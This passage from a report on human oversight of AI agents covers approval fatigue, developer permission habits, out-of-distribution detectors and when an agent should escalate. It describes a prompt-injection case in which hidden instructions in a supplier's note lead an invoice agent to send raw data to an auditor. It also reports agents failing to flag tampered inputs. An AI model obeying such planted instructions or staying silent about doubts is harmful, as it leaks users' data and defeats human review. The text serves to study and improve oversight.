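People are more likely to miss something simply because it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues described this effect in visual search in 2005, and later researchers found it in radiology, baggage screening and medical image classification. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The researchers told the students what share of each block was cancerous and gave no feedback during the main part. When the share was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Misses fell as cancerous cells became more common, while false alarms rose. People say "no" more readily when they expect the answer to be "no", and more practice with the same images doesn't remove that bias.

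The cells are hard to tell apart, so the 51.1% figure doesn't carry over to payments or commands, though the direction of the effect probably does. The 10% rate is still a hundred times the rate of dangerous requests in the 10,000 example.

Studies of approvals show a rough version of the same pattern:

| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
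| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |

The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute their different results to rarity alone. They also use different criteria for what counts as a bad request. In Yan's study, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only seven approved a public post saying that the user was away.

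Adding reviewers helps less than one might hope. If each reviewer is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. Epping and colleagues found this in practice: for cancerous cells at 10%, the majority of a group did worse than a typical member. With *p* = 0.136, three reviewers who vote would stop only 5% of dangerous requests. A company should instead let any one of them block the request, which would stop about 36%. Both figures assume that the reviewers err independently. Reviewers who see the same long run of harmless requests probably lapse together, so the real gain from a second or third person is smaller.

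Habituation is a separate cause. People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that tracked this decline with brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments. Habituation during the session fits the fall from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain most of the failure in Anthropic's test, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Either they had already formed the habit using other software, or something other than repeated prompts contributed.

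Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own check, may be one reason reviewers miss dangerous requests. A user who has seen an agent be right forty times has reason to expect it to be right again. Evidence from medicine is at least consistent with this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in patient messages drafted by AI. The result shows that experts can miss most errors even in readable text, but it doesn't prove automation bias, since physicians might miss as many errors in a colleague's draft.

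Reviewers also miss dangerous requests when the prompt hides an action's consequences, as the file-handling incidents in the previous section showed. This probably matters less in Anthropic's experiment, where the command was clearly dangerous to anyone who could read it.

### How developers review in practice

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code users shift from approving actions to watching the agent as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) among new users to about 9% among experienced ones.

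The agent asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may only reflect people finding the setting. Interruptions are also a poor substitute for refusals. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. Interruptions also come after the work has begun, which is too late to stop a bank transfer, though it is soon enough for a long edit.

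The agent also stopped on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster than people's interruptions as tasks got harder. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

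Anthropic reports that by the summer, 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 13.6% therefore applies only to requests that still reach a person.

Two studies from autumn 2026 asked developers about their habits. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another approved requests without much thought when a delivery was due.

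Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests. If they do, the average approval rate understates how carefully they review these requests. But these answers are self-reported, and the researchers think the share who have grown careless is probably higher than reported.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action. 64% said they often approved requests for at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Skipping the review can be sensible for a familiar, low-risk action, but it is harder to defend when the request is to read passwords.

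Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who checked most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap that chance could explain. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to have this habit than those who hadn't (70% compared with 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems were also more likely than others to report this habit for six of the seven types of action.

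Neither survey measured whether anyone missed a dangerous request, and both relied on volunteers. But they are relevant to the objection that Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake, because these developers were describing their normal work. About half of Wu and colleagues' sample worked with confidential code, and many developers across the two surveys still approved requests without looking closely.

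The surveys are also evidence against using software that learns an approval list from past decisions. If a user has clicked "allow" thirty times out of habit, a program that treats those clicks as a preference will make the habit permanent. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating habitual approvals as preferences.

### What improves review

**Fewer requests.** *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats the reviewer's attention as limited. Each question about a routine action uses some of it up, so a gate that requires approval for every action can be less safe than one that requires it for fewer. Suppose a gate sends the reviewer only 1,000 of the 10,000 requests, including eight of the ten dangerous ones, and lets the rest run. To stop 1.36 dangerous actions as before, the reviewer must now catch 17% of the eight, which is the rate in Anthropic's experiment early in a session.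 With reviewers who catch dangerous requests at that rate, cutting requests by nine tenths would save a great deal of time but stop no more dangerous actions.

There is little experimental evidence that people review requests better when they get fewer of them. In Yan's study, participants who had a model filter their requests saw ten instead of 18, but were no better at refusing the unwanted actions. A day of 18 actions may be too short to tire anyone, and Wu and colleagues still list whether the number of requests affects developers' attention as a hypothesis for others to test.

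**Visible consequences.** This has the best evidence. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that a user asks to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

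The researchers gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them malicious, through one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
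| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last interface would show that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer would still have to compare that with "summary totals only".

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference from the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 requests with each interface.

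With better prompts, reviewing 10,000 requests at these median times would take about 92 hours instead of 45, and reviewers would refuse about 14% of the harmless requests instead of 8%. Half the requests in the experiment were malicious, which gave people good reason to read them. The experiment can't show whether people would keep reading when only one request in a thousand is dangerous, which is the question that matters most to a company.

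In Wu and colleagues' study, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny. The comparisons may help by giving developers something concrete to check, or careful developers may use them more.

**Review of plans.** The 39% rejection rate is encouraging because it shows that people engage with the plans they read. Plan review also suits the problems developers most often need to correct. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. These studies don't show whether reviewers notice a dangerous step in a plan, since nobody planted one. Plan review would also have missed the leak to the auditor, because the user would have approved a sound plan before the agent read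 the supplier's note.

**Planted test cases.** Airport screeners and image labellers work through streams that contain known targets, and a company could similarly mix fake dangerous requests, which it would never carry out, into the requests its reviewers see. Epping and colleagues tested a version of this on a platform where people label medical images in contests. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the real images throughout, while the researchers varied the share of cancerous cells among the planted images, which came with feedback. People missed fewer real cancerous cells when the planted share was 50% than when it was 20%, but they also raised more false alarms.

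These studies provide no comparable evidence for agent approvals. A company with ten dangerous requests in 10,000 would have to plant 1,100 more to make even 10% of the stream dangerous, and the students who sorted cells at that rate still missed half of the ones they were looking for. Planting requests is more practical as a way to measure how many a reviewer catches. Fifty of them, spread over ordinary work, would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 15% from one who catches 60%, which counting approvals cannot do.

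## How a system can tell that an input is unfamiliar

An exception trigger usually relies on a detector, a program that scores how unfamiliar each input is. Detectors identify some kinds of change since training well but miss others entirely.

### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be an input, such as an invoice, and *y* the right answer to it, such as "pay" or "refuse". The system learned from examples with one joint distribution of inputs and answers, and in use it meets another. This difference is a distribution shift. The joint distribution has two factors, and either can change:

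$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The factor *p*(*x*) describes which inputs arrive, and *p*(*y* | *x*) describes which answer is right for each of them.

In a semantic shift, the system receives a new kind of object, for which it has no right answer to give. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs and receives a picture of an airplane. For the invoice agent, an example might be a court summons in its inbox.

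In a covariate shift, familiar objects appear in new conditions. For example, a supplier sends a phone photo of a crumpled invoice instead of a PDF. The input distribution *p*(*x*) changes, but the right answer is the same as for the PDF.

In a concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes. Suppose the company ends its contract with a cleaning firm, and the firm bills it again the next month. The invoice looks exactly like the previous one, but the agent should now refuse it. If *p*(*x*) hasn't changed, no score calculated from the invoice alone can reveal the problem. The agent has to check something else, such as a register of contracts.

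Designers also want different responses to these shifts. A good agent should read the crumpled invoice without asking a person for help. Li and colleagues found that the two aims can conflict. When they trained an image classifier to be unsure about foreign pictures, its accuracy on familiar objects in altered conditions fell by more than 10%.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain, wrong and dangerous

Unfamiliarity is easily confused with three other properties. The system is uncertain if it divides its probability among several answers, and wrong if the answer it settles on isn't the right one. A case is dangerous if a wrong action would do serious harm. Each property can occur without the other three:

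| Property | A case with only this property |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | A €40 invoice in Icelandic, the agent's first, which it reads confidently and correctly |
| Uncertain | A €60 laptop bag that the agent could book as equipment or as travel, when the accountant would accept either |
| Wrong | An ordinary €12 taxi receipt that the agent confidently books to the wrong department |
| Dangerous | The yearly €400,000 insurance premium, which the agent recognises and pays correctly |

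An approval gate for large payments may stop a legitimate insurance premium, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs may stop a legitimate Icelandic invoice, but neither stop prevents any harm. The costly payments are both wrong and dangerous, and a competent forgery can lead to one even when it looks familiar and the agent is confident.

Experiments show that classifiers can be uncertain about familiar inputs. ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, includes many pictures that show objects from several classes. Classifiers are unsure how to label them, although the pictures come from the same source as the training data. When Li and colleagues compared these pictures with unfamiliar ones, detectors based on uncertainty ranked the familiar picture as more familiar only about 60% of the time, while guessing would achieve 50%.

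A system can also be wrong about familiar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a model that fails to learn one traffic sign, a normal part of the roads the vehicle was built for, because its designers chose the training settings with the best overall score. Errors like this help explain why methods designed to find unfamiliar inputs generally do less well at finding wrong answers, a pattern that *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports from several recent studies.

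Harmful inputs that look familiar are a particular problem for agents. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered the material that agents worked from and examined all 30 runs in which one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed a task it had completed with unaltered material. In 27 of these runs, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. It didn't suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its input. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often the agent coped with altered material, but the agent rarely expressed doubts in these runs that could have triggered human intervention.

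### How detectors score an input

Most research on detectors uses image classifiers. For each class *k*, the network calculates a number *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*), called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The simplest detector flags an input when the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced this method as a standard for later methods to beat, and warned that the probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence.

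One reason is that softmax keeps only the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 11 and 3 give a highest probability of 0.9997, and so do logits of 5 and −3, although the network responded much more strongly to the first input. The energy score keeps this information:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

A higher energy score means a less familiar input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example in which the highest probability was 1.0 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one, too close for any practical threshold to separate. The energy scores for the same pictures were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

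Other detectors measure distance. Before it calculates the logits, the network turns the input into a list of numbers called features, *φ*(*x*). The Mahalanobis distance compares them with the average features *μ*<sub>c</sub> of each class, and uses the covariance matrix Σ to allow for how much the features normally vary:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (\varphi(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (\varphi(x) - \mu_c)$$

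Measuring an input's Mahalanobis distance from the class averages often fails to flag unfamiliar inputs that resemble a familiar class. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) improved detection by also taking into account the input's distance from the training data as a whole. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) instead measures the distance to the *k*-th closest training example, which requires no assumption about the shape of each class.

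A designer can also train several networks from different random starting points and see whether they agree, as *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed. If *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its probability, and a bar marks the average over the networks, their disagreement is:

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar{p}) - \overline{H(p)}$$

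Suppose one network gives a 99% probability that an invoice is genuine and another gives a 99% probability that it is forged. Their average is 50:50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The disagreement score is the difference, 0.92 bits. If both networks had given 50:50, the score would be zero. The score therefore separates a case that the networks learned to classify differently from one that is ambiguous to all of them. However, networks trained on more data agree more, even on objects absent from their training data. Li and colleagues found that this kind of score became worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures as the amount of training data grew.

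### Setting the threshold

A score needs a threshold, and the usual way to set one is to run the detector on familiar inputs kept back from training and choose the value that 95% of them pass. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique that makes no assumptions about the model, does this with a guarantee. If *u* is any measure of unfamiliarity and the designer has kept back *n* familiar cases, the new input gets a p-value:

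$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : u(x_i) \ge u(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

Suppose the company sets aside 999 invoices and nine of them score at least as high as the new one. The p-value is then 10/1,000, or 0.01. If the agent calls a person whenever *p* is 0.05 or less, it will stop at most 5% of familiar invoices on average. This guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as *ConfHit* (2026) explains. A busy December could break this condition if the reference invoices all date from the summer.

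The guarantee covers false alarms but not misses. A detector that scored every invoice at random would meet it but find only 5% of the unfamiliar ones.

Researchers usually report two figures for a detector. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. FPR stands for "false positive rate", because the field counts "familiar" as the positive result. In the terms used here, it is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counted as half. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

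Neither figure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the number of useless calls does. Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them are unfamiliar, and the detector finds 95% of these with 5% false alarms:

| | Inputs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts, or 1.9%, are real, meaning that the input is unfamiliar. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each alert would need 42 hours to check them all, and reviewers are known to miss rare targets. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.1% while the detection rate stayed the same.

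A company can also set the threshold by deciding what share of its alerts may be false. Bates, Candès and colleagues proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that conformal p-values can keep this share, on average, below a chosen limit. In the example, a 10% limit would mean raising alerts only for p-values of about 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 reference cases. The detector would also have to score the unfamiliar inputs above nearly all of the familiar ones. If it can't, the method still meets the limit, but it raises few alerts or none.

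### How well current detectors do

The example's detector, with an FPR@95 of 5%, is a good one. The 2020 comparison of energy and softmax used photographs of house numbers as the foreign data, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles in many training sets, and later tests have used harder pictures. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 detectors on a strong current classifier and reported the best one for each set of foreign pictures:

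| Foreign pictures | Unfamiliar pictures missed, at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| Places | 25.3% |
| NINCO, a set checked by hand for familiar objects | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The last set consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet itself that show something outside its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. These pictures are unusually hard to detect because the original labellers had accepted them as familiar. If the 100 unfamiliar inputs in the example were like these, the detector would find 35 of them, and only 0.7% of its alerts would be for unfamiliar inputs. All the results are also somewhat optimistic, because a company doesn't know in advance which of 21 detectors will suit the inputs it will meet.

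Rozumnyi and colleagues tested models that match pictures to words. When a language model listed close relatives of each familiar class for them to look out for, such as similar breeds or instruments, the best model missed 51% of the unfamiliar pictures instead of 72%. With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it missed only 6%. The model could therefore tell the objects apart, but only once somebody had named them, which weakens the case for exception triggers because designers can't name what they didn't foresee.

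Designers can instead tune a detector on examples of foreign data, but the published gains from this are misleading. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out that researchers usually tune a detector on some pictures from a foreign collection and test it on other pictures from the same collection. The detector can then succeed by learning to recognise that collection. Lee and Kang tested detectors on a collection they had never met, using 11 ImageNet classifiers and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The figures are average AUROC:

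| Detector | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning on foreign data | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear detector tuned on all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the tuned detector did worse than the untuned one. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not cause this problem, so the problem lies with more flexible tuning. A company that trains its detector on last year's strange invoices should reserve whole types of them for testing, such as all the invoices from one fraud.

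### What familiar data cannot teach

Better engineering may not remove these limits, because a detector normally learns from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, asked when this can work at all. They call detection learnable if some algorithm comes ever closer to the best achievable error as its training data grow:

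$$\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

Here *A*(*S*) is the detector that algorithm *A* builds from *n* familiar examples *S*, *R*<sub>D</sub> is its error on a mixture *D* of familiar and foreign inputs, and *h* stands for any detector the algorithm could have chosen. The same bound *ϵ*(*n*) must hold for every mixture under consideration. Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can satisfy such a bound for all possible mixtures, and that this can remain impossible even when familiar and foreign inputs never overlap.

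Suppose every invoice in a system's training data was for less than €9,000, and one arrives for €20,000. Invoices that large may be a rare part of the company's normal business, or they may be foreign to it. The training data is consistent with both possibilities, so any rule based on that data alone will give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argued that the result is less discouraging under realistic assumptions. They let the amount of data needed vary from case to case, and showed that detection is then learnable if foreign inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from familiar ones. They suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the benchmarks have helpful properties like this. A court summons probably lies far from any invoice, but a forger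 tries to make a fake invoice as close as possible to a real one.

Another approach is to train a generative model on familiar data to estimate how probable each input is, then flag the improbable ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can fail. A model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures, at 2.39 bits per dimension compared with 3.46 (a lower figure means more likely). Two other types of generative model gave the same result. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the effect is strongest when the unfamiliar pictures are simpler than the training set.

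The most likely input can also be a strange one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a trick, because typical sequences have about 600 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, so that a likelihood that is too high also counts as suspicious. The test solved several of the hard cases, though not all.

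Li and colleagues make a more general objection. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from some other distribution, but the common ones measure whether its features are far from the usual ones or whether the classifier is unsure of the label. In one of their tests, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and was then shown pictures of dogs. Its training had never required the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Larger models reduced such errors without eliminating them. Even a detector trained with access to the foreign pictures couldn't fully separate them from familiar ones, because some had indistinguishable features. The objection also applies to generative models, because deciding whether an input is foreign requires some idea of what foreign inputs look like.

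The argument is convincing about what detectors measure, but it weakens the case for detecting foreign inputs more than the case for exception triggers. If an agent can't decide between two accounts for an invoice, asking a person may be useful even if the invoice is familiar. Uncertainty about the label can therefore be worth measuring in its own right, since a company doesn't mainly want to know which distribution an invoice came from. The dog that the network confidently labels a cat remains a problem whether the aim is to detect foreign inputs or to decide when to ask a person.

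### Language models

Comparing an input with the training data is even harder for large language models, because their training data are vast and mostly unpublished. A company usually can't find out whether the data include anything like a given document. Data drawn from much of the web may include many Icelandic invoices, even if the company has never received one, but none of the company's own rules for cleaning contracts.

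The company can turn its own last 20,000 invoices into lists of features and measure how far each new invoice lies from them, as the nearest-neighbour method does. This detects invoices unlike those the company has handled before, which is a reasonable purpose for a trigger, but it doesn't show whether the model will handle them correctly.

Researchers therefore use four signals that stand in for distance from the training data. Each has cases that defeat it:

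| Signal | How to get it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words | A guess that the model has learned to rate as likely |
| Disagreement between samples | Ask the same question ten times and compare the answers | A mistake that the model makes every time |
| Self-reported confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | A model that is as mistaken about its reliability as about the answer |
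| Internal activations | Compare the numbers inside the network with those for familiar text | A provider that doesn't give customers access to them |

Agreement among ten samples from one model is weaker evidence than agreement among ten separately trained networks, because one model can repeat the same mistake every time. For example, a German invoice for "1.250 €" means one thousand two hundred and fifty euros, but a model that reads the dot as a decimal point may answer €1.25 all ten times, with high probability each time. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such probabilities are not always well calibrated, meaning they may not match how often the model is right.

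The detectors built for images transfer to text with mixed results. Li and colleagues tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another on sentence pairs from two collections outside its training data. At a 5% false alarm rate, detectors based on uncertainty missed more than 90% of the pairs from each collection. But one collection poses the same task as the training data, so the detectors may have been right to accept many of its pairs.

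Two papers from 2026 are more encouraging. *AP-OOD* (2026) scores a text from the features of its individual tokens, the word-like pieces that a model processes. It improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs to models that summarise or translate, such as a recipe given to a news summariser. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of each next token as a classification and applies detectors from image research to it. This method needs no extra training and only one answer from the model, and it accurately detected wrong answers in reasoning tasks. Wrong answers are closer to what a company wants to catch than unfamiliar texts are. But both methods use internal features, and *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) points out that many models don't expose these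 and that calculating with them can take a lot of computation even when they do.

### Failed tools and changed surroundings

An agent can also receive an ordinary request after its environment has changed. The bank's software may fail, a menu may move, or two instruments may give conflicting readings. The agent learns of such changes mainly through the results its tools return, and it handles errors much better than wrong results that look normal.

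Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured the difference with six models and 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares. In each faulty run, one tool call timed out, reported that the tool was missing, rejected a renamed setting, or returned a plausible but wrong value. A second model then judged from the agent's next message whether it had treated the result as a problem:

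| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row is a false alarm rate. If 100 of 100,000 tool results were wrong and a trigger called a person whenever the agent reported a problem, about 59 calls would be justified and nearly 27,000 would not. The six models, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so current figures may be better. In this test, the share of faults noticed was 9.3 percentage points lower for versions that reason at length before they act than for their ordinary counterparts.

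Kraishan also told two of the models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. They still detected about 60% of wrong values. In an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, a short warning did help, but the models were asked to judge a single result and had no task to continue. A separate check of each important result may therefore work better than a general instruction to be careful. Ordinary software can do some of this checking for a payment, for example by comparing the bank balance before and after.

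When a change causes visible trouble, stronger agents usually notice it. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took computer tasks that an agent could solve and changed one thing the solution relied on, such as by making a folder read-only. Each task still had another solution. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. When the researchers described the change in the instructions, the models recovered 72% of the loss on average.

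GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5%, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 55.3%, and weaker models often retried what had already failed. *STT-Arena* (2026) also reports that models kept following a plan after the situation had changed, and *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) reports that they got stuck calling tools that no longer existed. It makes sense to call a person when an agent has recognised a change but not found its cause. A trigger can detect this state from simple signs, such as three failed attempts in a row, without measuring how far the input is from the training data.

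In machinery, unfamiliar inputs can also come from faults in sensors and motors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to detect. Changes in how the craft responded to its controls were harder, because the detector that found them best was slow to raise the alarm. Results for delayed readings were difficult to interpret.

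Contradictory sensors need a check on the combination. If a warehouse vehicle's wheels report 2 metres per second while its camera shows that it is standing still, each reading is familiar by itself. A rule can call someone when the two speeds differ by more than a set amount:

$$|v_{\text{wheel}} - v_{\text{camera}}| > \delta$$

Comparing the wheel and camera readings catches both a slipping wheel and a frozen camera, without the designer having to list either fault. It misses any fault that distorts both readings in the same way.

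## When an uncertain system should ask for help

The argument for exception triggers rests on two premises: that the system can recognise an unfamiliar case, and that it asks for help when asking is worthwhile. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how likely the system is to be wrong, how serious a mistake would be, and how much time and effort asking would take. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out a rule for weighing these factors in programs that could decline to classify an input.

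### The basic rule

Let *p* be the chance that the system's answer is right, *c*<sub>error</sub> the cost of a mistake and *c*<sub>ask</sub> the cost of a question. If the person always answers correctly, asking costs *c*<sub>ask</sub>, while acting costs (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>error</sub> on average. The system should ask when acting costs more:

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{error}} > c_{\text{ask}} \iff p < 1 - \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

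Suppose a wrong payment costs the company €2,000 and a question takes up €10 of a clerk's time. The threshold for acting without asking is then 1 − 10/2,000, or 99.5%. An agent that is 99% likely to be right should still ask, because acting would cost €20 on average and asking costs €10.

The rule works only if the agent's estimate of *p* is well calibrated. Suppose the agent estimates *p* at 99.8% for an unfamiliar invoice, but the true value is 97%. It expects a loss of €4 and pays without asking. The real expected loss is €60, which is more than the €10 saved by not asking.

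In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) proved that if a system misjudges its accuracy by the same amount in every case, the expected loss rises with the size of the misjudgment. If the threshold for acting without help is 99.5% accuracy, an agent that is always 2.8 percentage points too confident behaves as if it were 96.7%.

Uneven errors are harder to find. If the agent is right on 99.8% of 990 familiar invoices and 97% of ten unfamiliar ones, its overall accuracy is 99.77%. A company that compared this with the agent's stated 99.8% would miss the higher error rate on unfamiliar invoices.

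The company can't easily measure the agent's accuracy on unfamiliar invoices separately either. To show with 95% confidence that the agent gets fewer than 0.5% of them wrong, the company would need to see it process about 600 without a mistake, and by then that kind of invoice would no longer be unfamiliar. This is a good reason to have the agent ask whenever an invoice is unfamiliar. Nobody has tested whether its confidence is reliable on such an invoice, and when an error costs 200 times as much as a question, even a small doubt justifies asking.

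### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

If the reviewer is right with probability *q*, asking costs *c*<sub>ask</sub> + (1 − *q*) × *c*<sub>error</sub>. The system should then ask when

$$p < q - \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this threshold for a model that can hand its work to a stronger one, but the same algebra applies when the reviewer is a person. With a reviewer who is right 98% of the time, the threshold falls to 97.5%. Asking about the unfamiliar invoice then costs €50 on average, €10 less than acting. If the reviewer is right only 97% of the time, asking costs €70 and the agent should act without asking. In this example, asking is worthwhile only if the reviewer's accuracy exceeds the agent's by more than half a percentage point.

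A single figure for *q* assumes that the reviewer is equally good at everything. In learning to defer, the system instead learns from past cases where the person does better. Each training example includes the input, the right answer and the person's answer, and the system learns to make predictions and to hand cases over at the same time. It can then concentrate on the cases that the person handles badly. Three invented kinds of invoice show why this matters:

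| Invoice | Agent right | Reviewer right | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Icelandic, which the reviewer can't read | 97% | 90% | €60 | €210 |
| With new bank details, which the reviewer can check by phone | 97% | 99.9% | €60 | €12 |
| The usual monthly bill | 99.9% | 99.5% | €2 | €20 |

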